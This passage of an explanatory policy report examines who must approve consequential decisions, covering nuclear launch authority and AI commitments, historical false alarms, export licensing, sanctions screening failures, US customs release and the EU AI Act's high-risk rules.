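- The Army had stopped paying for a database of civilian-harm incidents, due to enter use in October 2025.
- The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which federal law requires the Pentagon to operate, had lost many of its staff and leaders.
- The Army had stopped funding instructors for "red teams", whose job includes challenging a mistaken identification before a strike.

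The inspector general warned that the department might fail to comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law also requires. He recommended a plan to ensure compliance. The Pentagon's policy chief did not agree that a plan was needed, so the recommendation remained unresolved. The Joint Staff disputed some of the findings and said the department was still meeting its legal duties.

The cuts had practical effects. No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site before the attack, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg. On the day the inspector general's report appeared, the commander of the Iran campaign said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) notes that the abandoned database could have helped to do so. It also quotes a former head of harm assessments at the centre, who called the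 report a "whitewash" that understated the damage. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon might restore part of the programme.

Congress may still force the release of the Minab findings. The House's draft defence bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the final report to send it to the House Armed Services Committee. In October, officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way, and the 30 days would not begin while it continued.

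## What keeps the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands?

Only the president can order an American nuclear strike, and the president needs nobody's agreement. Rules, codes and locks are meant to stop anyone else from launching without that order. Most of these safeguards date from the Cold War, but since 2022 several governments have added promises about AI.

### From a warning to a launch

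The Congressional Research Service, which carries out research for Congress, has outlined how the United States would respond to a missile attack. With a few details from other public accounts, the sequence is:

1. Satellites detect the heat of the launches, radars later pick up the missiles, and officers assess whether the attack is real.
2. The president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders, who describe the attack and the options.
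3. The president picks a plan from a book in the "football", a case that a military aide carries nearby. If there is time, the president can ask Strategic Command, the headquarters for nuclear forces, to prepare a different one.
4. The president reads out codes from a personal card, the "biscuit", to prove who is speaking, and gives the order.
5. Strategic Command sends a coded message to the crews, who check that it is genuine and launch.

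Missiles fired from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and those from a submarine near the coast in about half that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. A president considering a first strike, or willing to retaliate later from submarines, could take much longer. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

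The military leaders in the conference advise the president but cannot veto a launch, and neither can Congress. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that his part in a launch would include helping to authenticate the order and making sure the president was fully informed. Authentication confirms that the president gave the order but doesn't test whether the order is wise. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service thinks legal doubts would be more likely to lead to discussion and a changed order than to a refusal.

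The legal basis for the president's power to order the use of nuclear weapons is less settled than the procedure. The Congressional Research Service treats the power as inherent in the president's role as commander-in-chief. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, it comes largely from policy tradition, which the National Security Council first put in writing in 1948. One bill in Congress would restrict the first use of nuclear weapons. Another would require the defence secretary to notify Congress, but not to get its approval, before carrying out an order to use them without a declaration of war.

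### Two officers and a coded lock

Under the two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its launch controls, and each must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step by the other. In the underground launch centres for land-based missiles, two officers check the order against sealed codes and then turn their launch switches at the same time. The switches are too far apart for one person to turn them all at once. Normally a crew in a second launch centre must do the same before any missile leaves.

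American nuclear bombs have permissive action links, coded locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right number. On American missile submarines, the crew needs a key from a safe, and the combination arrives with the launch order. British submarine crews could physically launch without a code from outside, so Britain relies more heavily on discipline and on procedures that involve several officers.

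The two-person rule is a legal barrier, so two officers could break it if they agreed to. Locks and separated switches are physical barriers, which still work when someone intends to disobey, but they depend on good procedures. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had for years set the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force has denied this.

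None of these barriers applies to the president. Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* that past reforms tried to stop rogue commanders and mistakes in silos, submarines or bombers, while today's reformers worry about an unwise first strike. Crews aren't supposed to act as a check on the president. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

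The same barriers give some protection against AI, because software can't turn a switch that has no connection to a computer. But a launch order reaches the crew as a message, and the crew can check only its format and codes. If faulty or hacked software sent a false order with valid codes, two careful officers would probably obey it.

### What governments have promised about AI

Congress addressed that danger in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. AGORA's copy, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, says American policy is that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three safeguards: how weapons function, how crews validate messages from their commanders, and the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decisions.

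Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section keeps final authorisation firmly under human control. The text is weaker than that, because it uses "should", gives no official a specific duty and sets no penalty. It also protects human action in the *execution* of a presidential decision, which is the work of crews and headquarters. The drafters took for granted that the president would make the decision personally.

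The other American commitments are policies. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) promised to keep a human "in the loop", and the White House restated that promise as a ban in its October 2024 framework for AI in national security. Britain and France made a similar promise jointly with the United States. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi of China agreed on a shorter statement, which the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) quotes.

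| Commitment | Operative words | Does it bind? | Does it still stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." | It is policy, which a president can change | No public replacement is apparent |
| British defence AI strategy, 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | It is policy | Apparently |
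| Joint paper by Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | "human control and involvement" in actions critical to "sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | It is a political promise | None of the three appears to have withdrawn it |
| US framework on AI in national security, October 2024 | Agencies may not use AI to "remove a human 'in the loop'" | It bound agencies, with no outside enforcement | Unclear |
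| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | It is a political statement | Neither side appears to have withdrawn it |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" | It is law, but only a statement of policy | Yes, it has no end date |

The October 2024 framework is in doubt because President Trump's June 2026 memorandum revoked some of the Biden administration's restrictions on military AI. The underlying policy may well have survived. In a report on bills that senators introduced that month, MeriTalk listed the ban on removing humans from nuclear decisions among the restrictions already reflected in Pentagon policy.

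The 2022 American wording is broader than the Biden–Xi statement, which covers only the decision itself, because it also covers "informing" the decision. An officer who tells the president that missiles are on their way is informing the decision, so a person should be in the loop at that stage too. The American wording still permits AI to produce the warning, as long as a person takes part before it reaches the president.

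### The bills of 2026

Four proposals in the Senate would have turned the policy into a firmer legal duty, each at a different point in the sequence:

- The Armed Services Committee's defence bill contains the ban on AI launch decisions, which members of both parties had sought in 2023, as the Arms Control Association notes.
- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would also ban AI in nuclear targeting, which the committee left out.
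- Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would write into law the existing ban on removing humans from decisions on nuclear use.
- Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would, in MeriTalk's words, stop the Pentagon using AI "to authorize nuclear weapons launches".

Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* summarises what appears to be Slotkin's bill differently, as a ban on using AI to "execute" a launch or detonation. If the summary is right, the bill would bar software from sending the command to a missile but wouldn't expressly bar it from recommending the launch. Gillibrand's targeting ban would apply at the earliest stage, since staff choose targets and write the plans in the president's book long before a crisis.

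None of these appears to have become law by early December 2026. Greenberg Traurig reports that the House subcommittee on strategic forces, which oversees nuclear weapons, will have new leaders from both parties. If supporters have to start again in January, they will therefore need to persuade some different people.

### China and Russia

The statement with Biden is China's clearest public commitment on AI and nuclear use. Two months earlier, at a summit on military AI in Seoul, China had declined to endorse a non-binding document that included the broader wording about "informing". The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear whether China or the United States has taken any steps in line with the 2024 statement. China also says it would never use nuclear weapons first, which limits when its leaders may launch but does not cover how they would use AI.

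Russia doesn't appear to have made a comparable promise. Its published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision for the president but contains no commitment on AI. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, in the 1980s. According to former Soviet officers, leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, it would pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker. Its designers had considered a fully automatic version, but the final system left the launch decision to people. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

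Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their declaration repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for them. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the declaration's other subjects as UN reform, fuel supplies and international courts, but not AI. According to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026), Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

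### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American warning headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, found that none had detected any missiles, and within minutes judged the alarm false. Somebody had fed data from a test scenario into the live warning system.

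The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning centre near Moscow, saw a report of one American missile launch, then four more. The computer rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new. Radar couldn't yet confirm or rule out an attack because the missiles would still have been below the horizon. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

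In both cases, people questioned the alarm and stopped it before it led to a launch decision. Petrov had no authority to launch, so a rule that kept only the launch decision in human hands wouldn't have covered his job. If software had replaced him and passed the alarm on, Soviet leaders would still have made the decision, but with a computer warning that missiles were minutes away.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on this earlier check. Suppose the yearly chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000, and satellites detect 99% of attacks but also produce one convincing false alarm every ten years. Over 1,000 years there would be about one true alarm and 100 false ones, so an alarm would have roughly a 1% chance of being real. Now suppose officers also wait for radar, which wrongly confirms a false satellite alarm only once in 1,000 times. An alarm that passed both checks would be real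 about nine times out of ten.

That improvement depends on the two sources making different mistakes. If one AI model interpreted both sets of data, and its error made the radar seem to confirm half of the false alarms, the chance that a confirmed alarm was real would fall to about 2%. In either case, the president would be told that satellites and radar agreed.

### AI before the decision

American policy encourages the use of AI in the stages before the decision. Section 1638 includes Congress's view that AI could help protect early-warning networks and make planning more efficient, but should be used with particular care. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is replacing much of the equipment that supports the president's decision, which some estimate at 250 separate systems. Each replacement is a chance to add AI. General Anthony Cotton,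 then head of Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI must never make nuclear decisions. He also called for research into the risks of AI influencing those decisions indirectly.

AI could improve warnings of an attack. Software that compared the 1979 display with the raw sensor readings might have found the mismatch in seconds, and a faster assessment would give the president more time to think. But there has never been a large missile attack, so developers would have to train a model largely on simulations and tests. Those are designed to look like real attacks, which is why the test data in 1979 was so convincing. The training data might also contain no example of an odd reflection from a cloud.

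Congress has asked for some of the necessary work. The defence act for fiscal 2022 ordered an independent review of safeguards against false warnings, which Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, welcomed. A later act required the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, which must report by 31 January 2027 on matters including how to maintain human decision-making. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the committee has no staff or budget of its own, and that by the end of June there was no public information showing whether it existed. Its remit covers the whole Pentagon, so it may say little about missile warning.

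A rule for the warning stage could require an officer to compare readings from two kinds of sensor before anyone told the president that an attack was real. The officer could not rely on the same AI model for both readings. Governments could also reduce the number of events that might be mistaken for an attack. The United States has proposed that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty notify each other of missile launches, but they haven't agreed. China reportedly gave the United States little notice before testing a submarine-launched missile in July 2026.

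Some analysts want the United States to give up the option of launching before enemy warheads land, so that a president would see whether a warning was true before retaliating. Others reply that a president can already choose to wait and would be unlikely to treat an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack, and that keeping both options deters enemies better. The case for waiting gets stronger if AI makes warnings harder to check. US submarines at sea could probably still retaliate after an attack, so the United States would lose less by waiting than a country whose missiles were all in known silos.

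## Who must sign for exports, sanctions and customs decisions, and what do machines decide?

Companies and trade officials handle too many shipments and payments to have two people check each one, as missile crews do with a launch order. American law therefore requires official approval for only a small share of exports, mostly goods with military uses. Companies decide on the rest themselves, often using software.

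### Five hundred converters

Suppose a company in Arizona sells 500 analogue-to-digital converters to an instrument maker abroad. These chips turn electrical signals into numbers and are useful in both radars and hospital scanners. The Commerce Department's control list covers 16-bit converters that take more than 65 million samples a second. The company's 16-bit converters take 80 million, and it needs a licence to send them to the buyer's country.

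| Step | Who decides | Main rule | What software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | The exporter | Commerce's control list | Can suggest a category |
| Party screening | The exporter | Bans and licence duties for listed parties | Compares names and flags matches |
| Licence application | The exporter | Export Administration Regulations | Submits the form |
| Agency review | Commerce, with up to three other departments | Executive Order 12981 and Part 750 of the regulations | Sends the file to reviewers |
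| Export filing | The exporter or its agent | Commerce and Census Bureau regulations | Checks the data and issues a confirmation number |
| Import release | The customs service at the destination | That country's customs law | Scores the risk and releases most goods |

Every later step depends on the classification. The manufacturer might sell the same chip in versions that take 40, 65, 80 and 105 million samples a second, all described on one data sheet. An AI tool that read the figure for the 65-million version would wrongly classify the company's chip as uncontrolled. The company would then not apply for a licence, so no official would review the sale. The company would state in its export filing that the goods needed no licence, and the government's computer would probably accept the filing, because it can reject a missing or invalid code but can't test the chip itself.

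Most American exports need no licence, and for those the company normally classifies its own goods. It can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department bureau that runs these controls, for a ruling, but usually doesn't have to. According to BIS's *Part 750*, the bureau answers within 14 days. No general rule requires a named person at the company to approve the classification. If the classification is wrong, the company can face a civil penalty of about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

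Companies may also be getting less help with these decisions. Powers (2026) observes in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry. Less help could make classification software more attractive to a small exporter without a specialist lawyer.

### Who owns the buyer?

The company must also check whether it may deal with the instrument maker. Screening software compares the buyer's name with the government's published lists of foreign companies and people subject to restrictions. A match with Commerce's Entity List usually means the exporter needs a licence, which it will probably not get. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that BIS granted only 16 new licences for companies on that list in the last three quarters of 2025.

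A name search can't show who owns the buyer. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed parties, then suspended it. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the new starting date as 10 January 2027. The rule adds stakes together, so it would cover an unlisted company owned 30% by one Entity List company and 20% by another. Screening software would miss such a company unless it had reliable ownership records. The rule will impose strict liability, according to Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026), so an honest mistake would not be a complete defence.

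For advanced AI chips, liability depends more on what the exporter knew. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence if the exporter knows that a foreign data centre will provide more than the computing power of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips to companies based in China and certain other countries. An exporter might therefore prefer not to ask who the data centre's customers are. Anticipating this, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use if the data centre won't provide information about its customer checks, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

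National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters should keep records of the data centre's checks and must resolve any warning sign before going ahead. These duties give investigators evidence to examine, but they don't require a particular person to approve the shipment. A company could therefore assign much of the checking to software, though it would remain responsible for the result.

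### Ninety days, and what silence means

Once the company applies for a licence for the converters, officials in the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review the application. In 1995, President Clinton's Executive Order 12981 gave these departments authority to review any application, and Part 750 puts this into the regulations. A department can tell BIS that it doesn't need to see certain types of application.

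The regulation allows 90 days for a decision, even if the departments disagree at every stage:

| Stage | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| BIS decides the application or refers it to other departments | 9 days | 9 |
| The departments recommend approval or denial | 30 days | 39 |
| The chair of an Operating Committee settles any disagreement | 14 days | 53 |
| A department appeals | 5 days | 58 |
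| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 days | 69 |
| The head of a department appeals | 5 days | 74 |
| The Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the Commerce Secretary, votes | 11 days | 85 |
| The head of a department appeals to the president | 5 days | 90 |

A Senate-confirmed official, or someone properly acting in that position, must sign the first appeal. Only the head of a department can take the dispute further. This prevents a junior official from holding up a sale indefinitely and means that a serious dispute reaches someone who answers to the president.

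A department that doesn't respond within 30 days is treated as having no objection. As with the load-shedding software that an operator can cancel, the record might look the same whether Defense Department experts studied the converters and were satisfied or never opened the file. BIS must still decide whether to issue the licence.

Part 750 requires a department that recommends denying a licence to give reasons and cite both a statute and a regulation, but it has no matching duty to explain an approval. When BIS intends to deny a licence, it must also tell the applicant which of its staff can discuss the decision. These rules protect exporters from arbitrary refusals, but someone investigating a bad approval may find little record of the reasoning, particularly if an AI summary of the application had left out a detail that should have raised concern. The regulation doesn't mention AI, but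 it requires BIS to conduct a "complete analysis" of each application, so approving one on a summary alone would be hard to justify.

Software that drafts the application creates a different risk, because a licence is void from the day BIS issued it if the application contained a false or misleading statement. If an AI tool's draft included a false civilian use for the converters and nobody corrected it, the company could find out after delivery that it had exported them without a valid licence.

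Reviews can also take longer than the 90-day limit, because the clock stops while the applicant supplies information or agrees to a delay, and during some checks on the buyer. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) cites a survey in which many companies reported long delays in getting licences for China. Of these firms, 82% thought that a Chinese or other non-American supplier could already fill the order. The figures show why exporters and officials might welcome software that speeds up the review, but they don't show that BIS should have approved the sales, because the survey came from the US-China Business Council, whose members want to sell to China.

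A senior official can also impose a licence duty on a single company by letter. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable AI models. The company couldn't exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the duty for Mythos 5. It is clear who authorised both actions, but they rest on the claim that providing access to a model can be an export, which Mondaq describes as legally novel.

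### The employee who may refuse to sign

If the company had designed its converters specifically for a missile, the sale would probably come under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which the State Department administers. Under the Arms Export Control Act, nobody may export a designated defence article without a licence, with limited exceptions. The regulations add an unusual check inside the company.

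An "empowered official" signs the application. According to CustomsMobile's *§ 120.67*, this person must work directly for the applicant or a subsidiary, hold a job with authority over policy or management, and have written power to sign. The official must also understand the export laws and the penalties for breaking them. Most importantly, the official must have independent authority to:

- inquire into any aspect of the proposed export;
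- verify that it is legal and that the information in the application is accurate;
- refuse to sign "without prejudice or other adverse recourse".

The empowered official therefore has a right to find out what is being sold and a right to refuse to sign the application. An official who thinks the buyer's story makes no sense can refuse, and the company may not punish that choice. Few approvers in other sectors have both rights. A power plant, for instance, needs a recognised reason to refuse a grid operator's instruction.

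The licence also needs the State Department's approval, so a company official and a government official can each stop a bad sale. The company's check is valuable because the company knows things that may never reach the government, such as a salesperson's doubts about the buyer. Software can't hold the company official's position, because the rule requires an employee who understands the law, but an AI tool could still write the whole application.

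The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) traces the requirement to July 1993, and DDTC's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) reorganised the definitions that include it. A company can face civil penalties of about $1.27 million per violation, or more for a large transaction. Under eCFR's *§ 127.11 Past violations*, someone convicted under the relevant criminal laws generally can't get another licence.

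The main weakness is that the company chooses and pays the person who is supposed to be independent. It could pass over an official who refused too often and give a different reason for doing so. The section provides no special procedure for complaining and sets no minimum time for reading an application. An official who receives 60 AI-drafted applications on a Friday afternoon can still refuse any of them, but is less likely to find a reason to.

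The empowered official has to sign only licence applications and other requests for approval. A company that wrongly decides its product isn't a defence article and needs no State Department approval may never ask the official to sign anything. The strongest sign-off rule in American trade control therefore depends on the same early classification as the converters.

### A name spelt differently

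Sanctions law usually bans certain dealings and lets companies choose how to prevent them. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, enforces bans on dealing with listed people and companies, and with some entire territories. It can impose civil penalties even on companies that broke the rules unintentionally. The maximum penalty under the main sanctions statute is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to CustomsMobile's copy of one set of regulations. A bank could therefore face a penalty of up to $377,700 for a forbidden payment of $1,000, whether a clerk, an ordinary program or an AI system let it through.

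Banks handle too many payments for people to read each one. Software compares the names on each payment with the sanctions lists and stops possible matches, and staff decide which of these to clear. Payments the software doesn't stop go through without human approval. If a match is genuine, the bank normally has to freeze the money or reject the payment, and report it to OFAC.

The difficult part is deciding how similar two names must be to count as a match. Suppose a sanctions list contains an invented person called Dmitri Ivanovich Chaikin, who opens an account as Dmytriy Chaykin. Without the middle name, the two versions differ by three letters out of 14, so a simple program would score them as a 79% match. Counting the missing middle name would lower the score to about half. A bank that set its threshold at 85% would miss him either way. If it lowered the threshold enough to catch him,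 it would also flag many innocent people.

*Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), a notice from OFSI, Britain's sanctions enforcement office, describes a similar case at Bank of Scotland. In February 2023, a sanctioned person opened an account there with a British passport. The passport had a slightly different spelling of the name from the sanctions list and no middle name, and the screening software raised no sanctions alert.

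The next day, separate software flagged the customer while checking for politically exposed persons, meaning people with prominent public roles and others close to them. It used a commercial list that included the passport's spelling of the name. A human reviewer began work 13 days later and found that the customer was under sanctions, but wrongly thought that Britain had removed the person from its list, as the EU had. The bank's instructions didn't explicitly tell staff to pass every possible sanctions link to the specialist team. The account stayed open for four more days, until staff investigating a related account noticed the problem.

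The customer received £76,000, of which £75,000 arrived after the review had begun. The software caused the first failure, but a person who had the correct name and the relevant facts failed to stop most of the money. OFSI imposed a £160,000 penalty, half what it would have charged if the bank hadn't reported itself. British civil liability was also strict by then, so OFSI didn't have to prove that the bank knew it was breaking the law.

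Afterwards, OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) recommended checking whether software can handle different spellings, and telling staff exactly when and to whom they should report a concern. These measures address both mistakes. Requiring a person to review each alert would not have helped, because the sanctions software produced no alert in one case and a person did review the alert in the other.

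### The daily email that stopped

TradeStation, an online brokerage in Florida, made a different mistake and failed to notice that its software had stopped working. According to OFAC (2026), the company used two layers of software to block customers in places under sanctions. In 2018 a new mobile platform accidentally disabled the second layer for mobile users. The software then checked the location of TradeStation's own server, in the United States, instead of the customer's location.

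The first layer still worked until June 2021, when an employee turned it off to install an update and forgot to turn it back on. For almost a year, customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea could trade through the mobile app. They made 481 trades worth about $4.4 million.

TradeStation's compliance staff received a daily email listing blocked login attempts. In September 2021 an employee learned that the subscription was about to expire but didn't renew it. The emails stopped, and the compliance staff didn't act on this for over eight months.

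TradeStation agreed to pay $1,110,661, although it had earned less than $2,000 from the trades. OFAC treated the company's disclosure and repairs as mitigating factors, but noted that it had warned TradeStation about its location software earlier in 2021. It urged other firms to test their controls regularly, including after a planned update. TradeStation's software was ordinary, but an AI system could fail unnoticed in the same way.

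OFAC doesn't generally require companies to buy screening software, but companies that go without it take a large risk. IMG Academy, an American sports school, signed tuition agreements with two people under sanctions and later settled for $1.72 million. According to Mondaq's *OFAC Enforcement Update*, OFAC considered the school reckless for not screening anyone.

New York State's financial regulator requires the banks it supervises to test their sanctions filters, and a senior officer or the board must certify compliance each year. Whoever certifies compliance is authorising the system as a whole, much as a manager approves the settings on a grid relay. This gives a named person a reason to ask whether the software works before a forbidden payment gets through.

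### Released by a computer, detained by an officer

The instrument maker returns 40 faulty converters to Arizona for repair, so American import rules now apply. The importer or a customs broker sends the details electronically to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). CBP's Automated Targeting System checks shipments against intelligence and rules about suspicious patterns, and gives cargo a risk score. If neither CBP nor another agency holds the converters, the release system can let them enter the country without an officer opening the box or reading the file.

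Officers concentrate on shipments that look risky. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2015 that the targeting system rated fewer than 1% of sea shipments as high-risk between 2009 and 2013. A score doesn't prove a shipment is illegal. An officer can look at other information, order a scan or open the container.

The law expects the importer and the broker to catch many of the errors that CBP won't see:

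| Who | Duty | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Importer | Use "reasonable care" when classifying and valuing goods | For negligence that lost revenue, up to twice the unpaid duty, capped at the value of the goods |
| Customs broker | Exercise "responsible supervision and control" over the customs work | A penalty of up to $30,000, or loss of the licence |

Reasonable care doesn't require a particular person to approve a customs entry. An importer can hire a broker, but still has to give the broker accurate information. An importer that copied a tariff code from an AI tool without comparing it with the product would probably struggle to show reasonable care. If it underpaid duty by $10,000, it could owe a penalty of up to $20,000 for negligence or $40,000 for gross negligence, on top of the duty.

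Individual customs brokers must pass an examination and hold a federal licence. They must supervise their employees, who can prepare entries without a licensed broker reading each one. This duty is closer to a grid operator's responsibility for a trainee than to an empowered official's signature. When judging the supervision, CBP can consider the staff's training and instructions, how often a licensed broker audits their work, and how many entries customs rejects.

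CBP could apply those factors to a brokerage that used AI to prepare 5,000 entries a day, but they don't determine how many entries a licensed broker would have to check. The rejection rate might also be misleading, because if CBP's system and the broker's AI tool failed to detect the same kind of mistake, CBP would reject few entries and the broker would appear to supervise well.

Human officers have a larger role when CBP wants to hold goods. Once the converters are available for examination, CBP generally has five working days to release or detain them. If it does neither, they are legally considered detained. If CBP hasn't decided whether to admit them within 30 days of receiving them for examination, the importer can challenge the delay as if CBP had excluded them. Inaction therefore keeps goods at the border, whereas in an export review a department that doesn't respond is treated as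 having no objection.

CBP must tell the importer why it has detained the goods and what information could speed up their release. Officers can seize goods that they have legal grounds to believe were imported illegally, and the owner can ask for them back or contest the case in court. The officer's evidence matters then, because a high computer score alone would be a poor explanation for taking someone's property. Officers normally don't have to explain why the system released a shipment.

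### What the agencies' AI inventories list

Federal agencies publish inventories of how they use AI. Inventories from the Department of Homeland Security, which includes Customs and Border Protection (CBP), have listed tools that help officers find anomalies in scans and identify risky crossings. A Commerce Department inventory included the search engine that exporters can use to check names against the government's combined screening list. It finds names with similar spellings and gives each result a score.

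These tools mostly direct human attention. The inventories show that a tool exists and what an agency wants it to do, but they don't normally show how many bad shipments it misses. Without that number, Congress and traders can't judge whether officers are checking the right shipments. The inventories cover only government tools, so they also leave out the software that companies use to classify goods, screen buyers and complete customs forms.

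### Europe's trusted traders

Under the EU's customs code, which has applied since 2016, national customs authorities must base their controls, apart from random checks, mainly on electronic risk analysis. They can release goods without examining them. Before making a decision that would harm a trader, they must usually explain their reasons and give the trader a chance to reply. US law also requires notice when Customs and Border Protection detains goods, so in both the EU and the US a trader gets more explanation when officials stop a shipment than when they release one.

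The European Commission's 2023 customs reform proposal would have companies enter information into one EU-wide data hub. The Commission expected AI to help analyse this information and predict problems before goods had left their country of origin. Under the proposal, customs authorities could let the most reliable companies, called "Trust and Check" traders, release some goods without active customs intervention.

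Trusted companies would give customs authorities access to their electronic records, which could allow better supervision than a quick check of a paper form. People would decide on a trader's status rather than on each shipment. If a trusted company's software gave a product the wrong tariff code, it could repeat the error thousands of times before an auditor checked. The EU's top court has ruled that an automated score can count as a decision when others rely heavily on it, but that ruling concerned personal data rather than companies' cargo.

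### The payments and shipments nobody reviews

In export control, sanctions and customs, people mostly review what the software has flagged, and nobody routinely reviews the rest. Suppose a bank screens one million payments a day, 20 of which involve people under sanctions. The software stops 5,000 payments, including 18 of the 20. At four minutes each, these take about 333 hours to review, or an eight-hour day for 42 people. The reviewers don't see the other two sanctioned payments, which are among the 995,000 that the software did not stop.

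Random samples work well for finding common mistakes. CBP uses them to estimate how well importers comply with trade law. If 2% of released entries had the wrong tariff code, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of them. But a random check of 1,000 of the bank's 995,000 payments would have only about a 0.2% chance of including either of the two forbidden payments. For rare violations, the bank would learn more by running 200 altered versions of listed names through the software. If 20 of them produced no alert, the bank would know that the filter missed some altered spellings, without waiting for a real customer to get through.

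Governments make some checks after delivery. In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS checked 1,840 buyers or shipments in 73 countries, according to Mondaq's account of its annual report. It made only 54 of these checks before deciding on a licence, and the other 1,786 after the goods had been exported. A late check can uncover a false buyer and lead to a penalty, but by then the converters may already be in a radar.

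Penalties rose sharply in 2025. BIS counted about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties, up from $16 million in 2024. OFAC's total rose from about $49 million to over $265 million, but Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* attributes about 81% of the 2025 total to a single case. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. The administration asked for 370 more enforcement posts.

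Higher penalties give companies a reason to look for their own mistakes, but they can also encourage paperwork that only looks careful. An investigator could ask for the results of tests with altered names, the date of the last software update, and a sample of goods that the classification tool had marked as uncontrolled. In the converter example, an engineer who reread the data sheets for 50 such products might notice that the tool had copied the wrong sampling speed. An official reviewing licence applications would never see the error, because the company would not have applied for a licence.

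## Do laws on AI and automated decisions require a human to approve them?

Laws on AI itself could close the gaps that older rules on grids, reactors, weapons and exports leave for software, across many sectors at once. Those passed so far mostly require that a person be able to supervise a system, not that anyone approve its actions. A Californian bill that went further ran into trouble, partly because it would also have covered equipment that must act in a fraction of a second.

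### What counts as high-risk infrastructure in the EU

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Under point 2 of its Annex III, these include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Oil pipelines aren't on the list, and railways and aviation come mostly under separate EU safety laws.

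A safety component is a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's recitals, which guide courts but don't bind them, describe a narrower group of systems that directly protect the infrastructure but that it doesn't need in order to function. Their examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

Software that proposes which feeders to cut would probably qualify, because cutting them protects the rest of the grid, but software that bids a battery's power into the market probably wouldn't. A demand forecast is harder to classify, because it is ordinarily a planning tool but an error in it can leave the grid short of power.

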